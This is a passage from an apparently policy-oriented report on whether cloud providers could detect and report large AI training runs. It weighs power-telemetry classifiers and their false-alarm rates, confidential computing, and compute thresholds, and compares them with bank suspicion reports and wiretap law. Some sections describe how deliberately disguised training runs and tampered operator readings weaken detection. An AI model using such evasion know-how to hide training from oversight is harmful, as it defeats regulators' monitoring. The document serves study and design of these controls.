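During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and start again, often about once a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls together. Inference is less regular because users send requests when they like. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as holding thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, while inference fluctuates at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding from cloud data centres that training left only about 3% of power capacity to spare, compared with about 21% for inference, because the chips used for training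 peaked together. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to show regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to or from the outside internet, whereas a service that answers users has to communicate with them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations and financial models, which also run large clusters hard. Ansari considered power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured its false-alarm rate. Several research groups have since tested finer readings.

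Heim and colleagues cited an earlier classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, that reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads of ten different model designs. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly generated the examples themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than real customers use. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

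Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a broader test. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering and scientific simulation, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Once a second they took nine readings that Nvidia chips supply as standard, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, none of which contains the customer's code or data. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It did well even on types of chip it had not been trained on.

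In practice, however, a larger share of a provider's flags would be wrong, because training would be much rarer among ordinary customers than in the experiment, where it made up more than 60% of the runs. If a provider screened 10,000 jobs and 100 were training runs, then at these error rates it would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 303 of the other 9,900. About three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Screening only the largest customers would help, since large training runs make up a larger share of their work.

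The provider can also choose how readily to flag a customer. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training, and its user sets the threshold for raising a flag. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a provider would set a higher one to avoid bothering legitimate customers. A law that requires detection without specifying an acceptable error rate would let the provider choose the threshold, though a customer may lose access because of a false alarm.

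Training runs are harder to detect when they are deliberately disguised. In the hardest test, the people disguising the runs knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, and the improved version recognised 43 to 87% of the disguises it had not seen before. Training across several chips was easier to recognise than training on one, which is encouraging for detecting large runs. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, a thousandth of the number in the start-up's cluster.

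These readings also depend on software that the machines' operator can control. A provider checking a tenant can generally trust its own instruments, but a regulator checking a company that trains models in its own data centre has less reason to trust the company's readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need hardware that protects the readings from tampering. Several of the biggest cloud providers also develop AI, so this is a practical problem for any rule that covers their internal use.

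An independent sensor is one possible answer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was particularly recognisable when it updated the model's parameters, because inference has no such step. This method would require an inspector to have physical access to the machines, and probably a continuing presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip, so they could not show what the signal would look like in a cluster.

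A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that finds the repeating pattern of training in such a meter's readings and tracks it as the pattern speeds up or slows down. The detector needs at least two readings a second. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, it recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

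With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a building with no large training run could trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested combining the evidence over a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. This method still caught 87% of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they found.

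All of these results come from simulated power data. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The detector also identifies training by a rhythm that other activities can share. For example, a company that runs a finished model over a huge batch of documents may repeat the same steps across many chips at regular intervals. A rule on training would not cover this work, but the detector could flag it as training.

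None of the three 2026 studies classified a real customer's run on thousands of chips. They make it plausible that a provider could recognise undisguised large-scale training without reading any code, but the error rates in commercial use are still unknown. To establish how large each model is, the provider must also work out which machines are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues suggest using the traffic between machines, which can indicate that two of them share a job even when the job itself is unknown.

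### Code, data and confidential computing

The start-up's code and data would show whether it was training one model or several, how many parameters each had, and whether the training text consisted of novels or virus genomes. Providers do not normally inspect customers' code and data, and *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google limit their own ability to do so. All three encrypt stored data or let customers encrypt it. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers hold the encryption keys, so the provider cannot read the data it stores.

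Ordinary encryption usually doesn't protect data while a computer is working on it, because the computer has to decrypt the data first. Confidential computing protects the data at this stage by processing it in an isolated part of the hardware that even the machine's owner can't look into. Amazon's version, according to Lu, limits its staff to a set of maintenance commands that can't reach customer data. The H100 also has such an isolated area. If the start-up used it, the provider could not examine the training code even if it had good reason to be suspicious. The provider would still know how many chips it had rented out and for how long, and could still measure the electricity they used.

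The same technology might let customers prove specific facts about their work, with the protected hardware certifying each fact so that the provider or a regulator can check it without seeing anything else. Heim and colleagues suggest a developer could prove that it had run a certain safety test or had not used a certain dataset. It might also prove how much computing a training run had consumed, though researchers have explored this less. In 2024 these techniques were not yet proven in commercial use, and they depend on the customer's cooperation. A regulator could require such proof before a large run starts, which would put the burden on the customer and mean the provider would not have to conduct a search.

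Detailed usage readings could reveal private content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine readings as protecting privacy because they show only the physical effects of a computation, but finer measurements of such effects could let a provider learn things that the customer used encryption to hide. A rule that permits "technical data" and forbids "content" would need to limit how detailed the technical data may be.

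### What the size of a run leaves out

Even a provider that knew the exact number of operations would know little about what a model is for or how dangerous it is. The start-up could use the same 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to build a chatbot, a weather model or a system for designing proteins. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. At 40% utilisation the start-up would pass 10²³ operations in about nine hours, but its provider could not tell from the power supply whether the model produced language.

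The American proposal of 2024 went beyond technical conditions and also covered whether a model had capabilities that could help with cyberattacks. Lu objects that the proposal did not say who would determine this or how. A provider can't tell from chip-hours or power readings, so it would have to test the model, examine the training data or take the customer's word for it.

Size thresholds are also hard to apply to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because a developer can adapt a capable model with a small fraction of the computing that went into the original. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model after using more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose the start-up is fine-tuning a model that originally took 4.5 ×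 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, which the start-up would cross at 40% utilisation but not at 20%. To apply this test, its cloud provider would need to know which model the start-up began with and how much computing another company had used to train it, perhaps years earlier in a different data centre.

Much of what a model can do now also depends on what happens after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways this happens. A model can improve its answers by working on each question for longer or by trying it many times, and the paper cites a small open model that matched larger reasoning models this way. Engineers can also give a model better tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown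 security flaw. The paper also cites research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

Heavy inference therefore weakens the link between training size and risk. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that does much more computation per question. He finds that the main European and American training thresholds do not account for inference. Goemans and colleagues expect rules on training to remain important but to need support from other measures, including oversight of cloud services that run finished models.

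Inference also makes it harder to define the category that the classifiers try to detect. In reinforcement learning, a common way of improving models after their first training, the model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, but it is also part of training. A rule has to specify whether those operations count, and a provider would then have to attribute them to the right model.

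A provider could apply the same formula to inference to estimate how heavily a customer uses a model. Heim and colleagues see this as a rough guide to how many copies are running and how fast. Finding out whether people are using the model to write malware would mean looking at their questions. Ansari notes that this affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. Many of those users would be the start-up's customers and have no contract with the cloud provider.

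### How far a provider has to look

How much a provider must find out depends largely on what triggers the rule. A provider can check the capacity test in the chip-export rule of November 2026 against its own equipment list. Under a rule that counts operations, like the EU's, it needs utilisation readings for any customer near the threshold. If a rule applies only to training, the provider must also determine whether the customer's work is training. If a rule applies to models with dangerous capabilities, the provider needs access to the model or its data, or a customer willing to prove what they contain.

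Lu draws a similar legal distinction. She considers it permissible to make providers report objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, but sees serious constitutional problems in requiring them to judge a model's capabilities or open encrypted data. That distinction favours simple triggers, although they are the least useful for judging danger.

Similarly, the more certain the law requires a provider to be, the deeper it has to look into its customers' work. The provider that screened 10,000 jobs has about 400 flags, roughly 300 of them wrong, and it cannot tell which from its readings. It could report all 400 customers to the government. To report only those it flagged correctly, it would have to question the customers, measure their machines more closely or ask to see their code.

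## Identity checks and suspicion reports: how banks do it

A bank in that provider's position, with 400 flagged customers of whom about 300 had done nothing wrong, would have to report all 400 if it had reason to suspect them all of breaking the law. It would not have to find out first which of them had actually done so. It could not tell any of the customers about the reports, and none of the 300 could sue it for the mistake. Egan and Heim drew on this system when they designed their scheme for cloud providers.

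The system goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which gave the government information about bank customers by empowering the Treasury to make banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1992, Congress added a general power to require suspicion reports and gave banks immunity for filing them. It made identity checks compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes most of the detailed rules and collects the reports.

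### From opening an account to filing a report

Before the start-up can pay for its 8,000 chips, it needs a bank account. Every bank must run an anti-money-laundering programme with written procedures, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit, according to Civic Source's copy of *31 U.S.C. § 5318*, the main section of the statute. When a customer opens an account, the bank must take reasonable steps to verify the customer's identity, keep a record of the information it used, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists.

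A company can conceal the people behind it, so the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, defines these owners as every individual who directly or indirectly holds at least 25 per cent of the equity, plus one person who controls the company. If five investors hold 20 per cent each, the bank identifies only the person in control. The 2024 cloud proposal used the same 25 per cent threshold, so a provider could also have missed those five investors unless one of them exercised substantial control.

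Under the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the bank then uses what it has learned to build a risk profile of the customer and monitors transactions against it. The start-up might tell its bank to expect a few large payments from investors, a monthly payroll and very large cloud bills. That profile would cover a $2 million transfer to a data centre but not a stream of cash deposits.

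Banks file two main kinds of report. A currency transaction report is automatic: the bank files one whenever a customer pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgment. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the government's online collection of regulations, requires one when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

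- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from.
- The customer has designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

"Reason to suspect" is much like the broad definition of "knowledge" in the export rules, because a bank can break the rule by overlooking what it should have noticed. The bank has 30 days to report after first detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the crime is ongoing and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the authorities at once. It keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years.

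Splitting cash into smaller deposits to avoid the $10,000 report is itself a crime, called structuring. A cloud rule would probably need an equivalent offence for customers who divide a training run among providers.

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, about 13,000 a day, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for calendar year 2025, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The two periods are offset by three months, which seems too little to explain the gap.

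### Secrecy and immunity

The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, forbids a bank and its staff to tell the customer or anyone else involved in a transaction that it has been reported, or to otherwise reveal that a suspicion report exists. Government officials are under the same ban except where their duties require disclosure. If the customer later sues someone and subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and must tell FinCEN about the request.

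The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), from FinCEN and the federal bank regulators, defends this secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports.

Under the same statement, banks may tell customers more than many banks had assumed. A bank may ask where money came from, discuss the dates and amounts of suspicious transactions, and explain that it is closing an account because it suspects fraud. It may do so even if a perceptive customer could guess that a report exists, as long as nobody confirms it. A start-up could therefore clear up a misunderstanding with its bank, but it would not know whether the bank had already filed a report with the government.

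A bank that reports a possible violation is immune from liability to anyone under federal law, state law or a contract, both for reporting and for not telling the customer. A federal court in Texas reaffirmed the scope of this protection in *Whitney National Bank v. Karam*, a 2004 decision that FinCEN publicised. The statute does not mention good faith, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must report in good faith to be protected. The immunity does not stop the government from penalising the bank.

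A bank employee decides that a customer is suspicious, and no judge or agency has to approve the report. Since the customer cannot find out about the report, they have practically no one to appeal to.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms have lightened these duties without removing any of the main steps. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators told banks that they did not have to report a customer merely for handling sums close to $10,000, or write down why they did not report someone. They also did not have to conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity had continued. That supposed duty grew out of a suggestion FinCEN made in October 2000, which people gradually came to treat as a requirement. FinCEN said it did not want banks to spend resources on work that gave investigators nothing they needed.

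In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account (*CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs*, 2026). FinCEN had already delayed reporting duties for investment advisers until January 2028.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, not yet final, that would let banks concentrate on their riskier customers and activities. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this as a move from technical compliance to effectiveness, with regulators concentrating on significant or systemic failures. Three bank regulators published matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, and would give banks credit for using AI and other advanced monitoring tools.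 Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported in late October that people still disagreed about whether the rule would make supervision smarter or weaker.

A final rule in August 2026 permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In Egan and Heim's design, a cloud provider checks a customer's statements about its owners against official registers. No national register now covers the owners of most American companies, so a provider would depend largely on documents from the customer.

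On 19 November, the same day as the new rule on remote access to chips, FinCEN proposed a rule on customer checks. It would make the February relief permanent and specify what banks must collect about each owner (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). It would also confirm that banks may ask for more. Comments close on 19 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms*, 2026). FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

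Penalties have stayed high. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations.

### How the Supreme Court let it stand

Bankers, the American Civil Liberties Union and several depositors challenged the Bank Secrecy Act soon after the Treasury put it into effect. They argued that banks forced to copy customers' cheques acted as government agents and so seized the customers' records in violation of the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge six to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

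Justice Rehnquist's opinion for the Court answered that the bank was itself a party to the transactions, that keeping a record of them was not a seizure, and that the government would still need a subpoena or other legal process to see the record. The Court also upheld the duty to report large cash transactions. It did not decide the depositors' own Fourth Amendment objection to those reports, because none of them claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000.

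Justices Powell and Blackmun cast two of the six votes, and Powell wrote separately that extending the reporting duties significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. He thought that financial reports would at some point reveal too much about a person's activities and beliefs.

Two years later, legal process turned out to give depositors little protection. Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia and served grand jury subpoenas on two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that even if they were, he could not object on Fourth Amendment grounds, because the records belonged to the banks. A depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the other will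 pass the information to the government. This was so even though the Bank Secrecy Act had required the banks to keep the records.

Justice Marshall, who had dissented in both cases, pointed out that the rulings left depositors no point at which they could object. In 1974 the Court had told them that an objection to record keeping was too early because the government had not yet asked for anything, and by 1976, after the government had asked, the objection was too late.

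These precedents fit a cloud provider's billing records well, because the provider is a party to the rental and needs to know how many chips the customer used. They fit the computation itself less well, because the provider is not a party to whatever the customer calculates on the rented machine. The Court has also since narrowed the *Miller* rule for some digital records. Neither decision concerned a general duty to report suspicions, which demands more than copying cheques and reporting large cash transactions.

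### Congress's answer and its exceptions

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally use a subpoena, summons, search warrant or formal written request, unless the customer consents. Unless it has a warrant, the agency must normally notify the customer beforehand that it wants the records and why. The customer then has 10 days from delivery of the notice, or 14 from its mailing, to ask a court to block the request. A court can postpone the notice, usually for up to 90 days, if the notice might lead someone to flee, destroy evidence or threaten a witness.

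This gives customers notice, a stated reason and access to a judge, which is much of what the Court had refused them. But the Act does not apply these procedures to grand jury subpoenas, which the agents had used against Miller. It also makes exceptions for bank examiners and intelligence agencies, and it does not bind state or local governments.

The most important exception for delegated enforcement covers information that a federal law or regulation requires a bank to report. Banks send FinCEN millions of suspicion reports each year without notice to the customers, whereas an agency that asks for one customer's statements may have to notify that customer and wait.

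The Act also protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. If the start-up is a corporation, as most start-ups are, it has no rights under the Act even at its own bank. Congress could write a similar law for cloud customers, but copying the 1978 definitions would leave out nearly everyone who trains large models.

### What the reports achieve

Banks must choose which suspicious transactions to report, and the law gives them an incentive to report too many. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) analyses this problem. In its model, a bank sees signs of crime that the government cannot. The government can investigate only some cases and uses the bank's reports to choose them. If the fine for missing a money launderer is too low, the bank has little reason to monitor transactions or report them. If the fine is too high, the bank reports transactions it hardly suspects,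 and the government can no longer tell which ones the bank thought were serious.

A simplified version of the bank's decision shows the effect. The bank will report a transaction if:

probability of a crime × probability that the government discovers the omission × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose that a report costs $500 to prepare, the government discovers one in ten unreported crimes, and the fine for each is $1 million. The bank then reports any transaction with more than a 0.5% chance of being criminal, or one in 200. If the fine rises to $10 million, it reports anything above one in 2,000. The government receives many more reports, but each is much weaker evidence of a crime. In the extreme case the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than it would from an unsorted list of transactions.

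Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $4,500 would bring the bank back to the one-in-200 standard even with the $10 million fine. Immunity and secrecy make the problem worse by removing the lawsuits and complaints that would otherwise make a bank hesitate to report an innocent customer.

Takáts also found that the American record fit his model, since fines and reports had increased without a matching increase in money-laundering prosecutions. But other things changed in the same period, including which businesses had to file, so these figures don't prove that fines caused the excess. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published more direct evidence from a survey of 19 banks. In one year, these banks had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicion reports. At the median bank, about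 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The 19 banks employed some 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion on it.

Smaller banks spend less on compliance in total, but it takes up a larger share of their operating expenses. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 banks and found direct compliance costs of about $14,000 to $21 million a year. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest.

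FinCEN replies that a report can be useful even if no one acts on it when it arrives. Investigators search past reports when a name comes up. According to FinCEN, officials ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, and 464 agencies had access to its search tool. About 91% of the users who answered its survey called the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes Guy Ficco, head of criminal investigation at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), who calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

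His division's figures only partly support that claim. In fiscal 2025 the main subject of 88.6% of its new investigations appeared in at least one bank filing, but only 11.7% of investigations began with one. Suspicion reports started about nine-tenths of that 11.7%, or roughly one investigation in ten. The 88.6% is harder to interpret because it includes the automatic cash reports, and a business owner under investigation for tax fraud may well have deposited more than $10,000 in cash at some point.

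FinCEN also reports that people under investigation in five FBI programmes, including terrorism, organised crime and complex financial crime, appeared in about 20,000 of the suspicion reports filed that year, or roughly 0.4%. The other 99.6% may have helped other agencies or may help the FBI later. But FinCEN's figures mostly count searches and matches, which do not show how many convictions would have failed without the reports.

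The library argument answers part of Takáts's objection, because a good search tool lets investigators ignore weak reports until they need them. It does not address the harm to innocent customers, whose names also stay in the library and who cannot correct their entries.

A cloud provider would face the same incentives. Each of its 400 flagged customers has about a 25% chance of conducting a real training run, and the maximum civil penalty under the 2024 proposal for a rental like the start-up's was about $46 million. Even if the government discovered only one omission in a hundred, failing to report a customer would carry an expected penalty of up to $115,000 (0.25 × 0.01 × $46 million). The provider would report all 400 unless each report cost more than that.

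### Checking cloud customers like bank customers

Businesses that would have had to carry out the 2024 proposal strongly opposed it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud companies, web hosts and data centres, argued that a provider cannot know who is foreign until it has checked everyone. A foreign hacker can claim to live in Ohio, so a provider afraid of large fines might also verify customers who say they live in the United States, although the proposal did not require it.

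The Coalition also disputed the cost. The Commerce Department had estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each check, while a 2022 survey of banks found that a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. For a provider with a million customers, the total would be $39 million at the department's rate and at least $500 million at the banks'. The comparison is not quite fair, because a bank's full review of a customer can involve much more than confirming a name and address. The survey also came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews. The department's $39 might cover a routine identity check, but it is unlikely to cover an investigation of a start-up with owners in three countries.

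Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, rejected the comparison with banking. Banks work within international agreements and shared standards for verifying identity, and European countries impose similar duties on their own banks. Cloud companies have no such standards, and their foreign competitors generally do not check customers, so both honest and dishonest customers could switch to foreign providers. Voci added that small providers would struggle to pay for compliance teams, and that sharing information about threats can expose a company to legal claims. Banks are immune from such claims when they report to the government.

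Perhaps the most damaging criticism came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the government. It concluded in 2023 that identity checks on foreign cloud customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers, as the Coalition quotes it. The committee also expected friction with allies whose help the United States needs against cyberattacks. Some of its members came from industries that the rule would affect, but its doubt that the checks would reduce abuse has a good practical basis. Voci describes attackers who use stolen American credentials and prepaid cards and abandon a server before anyone investigates.

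These objections mainly concern hackers who need a few cheap servers for a short time. The start-up could not pay for its $23 million rental with a prepaid card. The high computing threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would also leave a provider with few customers to examine. If 100 customers crossed it, reviewing each at the banks' highest cost of $4,500 would come to $450,000. The $4,500 is about 0.02% of the start-up's bill, so a provider could afford to look into its owners, funding and purpose, which would be excessive for someone renting space for a blog.

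This reply works well for Egan and Heim's scheme but poorly for the 2024 proposal, which tied its reporting duty for large AI models to identity checks on every foreign cloud customer, however small. Voci asked the department to write separate rules for hacking and AI, and the difference in scale supports that request. A high threshold also does not stop a determined evader who sets up a front company with real documents.

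The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, and has never raised it for inflation. A fixed computing threshold would become outdated much faster. Cloud providers might also make little use of information sharing, which Heim and colleagues hope will catch training runs divided between providers. Banks already have legal protection for sharing information about suspected money laundering with each other, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Yet only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicion reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4%, mentioned such sharing.

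### The missing crime

Money laundering is a legally defined crime, so a bank that files a suspicion report is pointing to a possible violation of law. Training a large AI model is usually legal, and a cloud provider that discovered the start-up's training run would have found a customer using rented chips for their intended purpose.

A report that a customer has crossed a computing threshold is therefore more like a cash report than a suspicion report, because it records a fact without alleging wrongdoing. The arguments for secrecy mostly don't apply either, since there is no suspect to alert. A bank may tell a customer that it is reporting a large cash deposit, and a provider could just as easily send the start-up a copy of the report and let it correct mistakes. The notification procedures in the 2024 proposal leaned in this direction.

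Egan and Heim's "high-risk" profiles would require something closer to suspicion, and a provider would find this harder than a bank does because there is no underlying crime to look for. The statute requires FinCEN to publish patterns of money laundering at least twice a year, which it can draw from decades of reports and prosecutions. No government has a comparable record of dangerous training runs. Banks can also compare a transaction with the customer's usual behaviour, but that comparison is less useful to a cloud provider, because an AI start-up that rents fifty times as many chips as last year may simply have raised money. If the provider had immunity for reporting the start-up and had to keep the report secret, the start-up could come under official suspicion without anyone having to say what law it might have broken.

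The bank model fits export controls better, because those controls do define a violation. A provider that suspects a Singaporean customer of concealing a parent company in Shenzhen can name the licence requirement the customer may be evading, and the customer has a reason to conceal the parent. The November 2026 rule nevertheless relies on licences and due diligence, and imposes no general duty to file secret suspicion reports about customers.

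## Access orders and built-in interception: how telephone and internet companies do it

A bank monitors all its customers and decides which of them to report, but a telephone company normally waits until an official names a target and a judge or other authority approves, and then carries out the order. American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Banks and other businesses filed about 2,800 times as many suspicion reports in fiscal 2025.

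### A wiretap from application to delivery

Suppose FBI agents believe that the start-up's founder is defrauding investors over the telephone. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, they need approval from the Justice Department before they apply to a judge. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, an agent must swear to a written account of the suspected crime, the telephone line and the kind of conversations the agents expect to hear. The agent must also explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

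The judge hears only the government's side. To grant the order, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the founder is involved in a crime on the statute's list, that the wiretap will pick up conversations about it, and that the founder uses this line. The order specifies the person, the line, the offence and the period. It also directs the telephone company to give the agents whatever technical help they need, with as little disruption to the founder's service as possible. The government pays the company's reasonable expenses.

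The company separates the founder's calls from everyone else's and sends them to the agents, without ever having to form an opinion about the founder. The agents must try not to intercept unrelated conversations. The order lasts at most 30 days, and each extension requires a new application and the same findings. The judge must have the founder notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone the notice for good cause. Prosecutors who want to use the recordings must give the founder the order and the application at least ten days before trial, and the founder can ask the court to exclude calls that the agents intercepted unlawfully.

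A bank customer named in a suspicion report has none of these protections. But the wiretap procedure also has gaps. In some emergencies, agents can start listening without a judge's approval, provided they apply for it within 48 hours. The statutory right to have evidence excluded covers telephone calls and spoken conversations but not email or other electronic communications. To exclude those, a defendant has to rely on the Constitution.

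Wiretaps are also expensive, which discourages casual use. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963 and ran for 47 days, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

### The duty to build in interception

In the early 1990s the FBI worried that digital switching and mobile phones would make court-ordered wiretaps impossible to carry out, and in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Its main duty, set out in the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* (2019), is that a telecommunications carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver only those to the government at a location away from the carrier's premises. The carrier must be able to do the same with call-identifying information, such as the numbers a subscriber dials.

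The Act specifies what the network must be able to do and largely leaves the engineering to the industry. Law enforcement cannot use it to require a particular design or forbid a new service. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can write its own standard if someone shows that the industry's is deficient. British law gives ministers more direct power to order such capabilities.

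A carrier also does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If the customer holds the only key, the carrier hands over scrambled data. Police and federal agents encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them (93%).

The Act also tries to prevent unauthorised use of the built-in capability. Under the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements* and the provisions printed with it, an interception on a carrier's switching premises requires a court order or other lawful authorisation. One of the carrier's employees must also activate it, so the government cannot switch on a wiretap from its own office.

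Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* and the sections that follow it assign the cost according to the equipment's age. For equipment in place by the start of 1995, the government had to pay for the changes or wait until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded the equipment. For newer equipment, the carrier pays unless the FCC finds that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". The Attorney General can then offer to cover the extra cost, and if the government will not pay, the law treats the carrier as compliant. Officials must therefore consider whether a capability is worth its price, which the 2024 proposal for cloud providers did not require.

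CALEA exempts "information services". The FCC extended the Act to broadband and some internet telephone services in 2005, but ordinary cloud computing remains outside it, so the Act does not require a cloud provider to build a way to intercept the start-up's work.

### Stored data and rented computers

Investigators who want information that a company already holds generally use the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It requires stronger legal process for more revealing information. Applied to the start-up's rental, the levels look roughly like this:

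| What investigators want | Usual process | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, login times, internet addresses, type of service, means of payment | Subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval in advance | Relevance to an authorised investigation |
| Other records, such as detailed chip usage or network traffic volumes | Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
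| Stored code, data and messages | Search warrant | Probable cause |

The text of the Act still lets the government obtain some stored content without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs one for the contents of email, and large technology companies now generally insist on one. Investigators can also tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek an order. The government often does not have to notify the customer, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling them.

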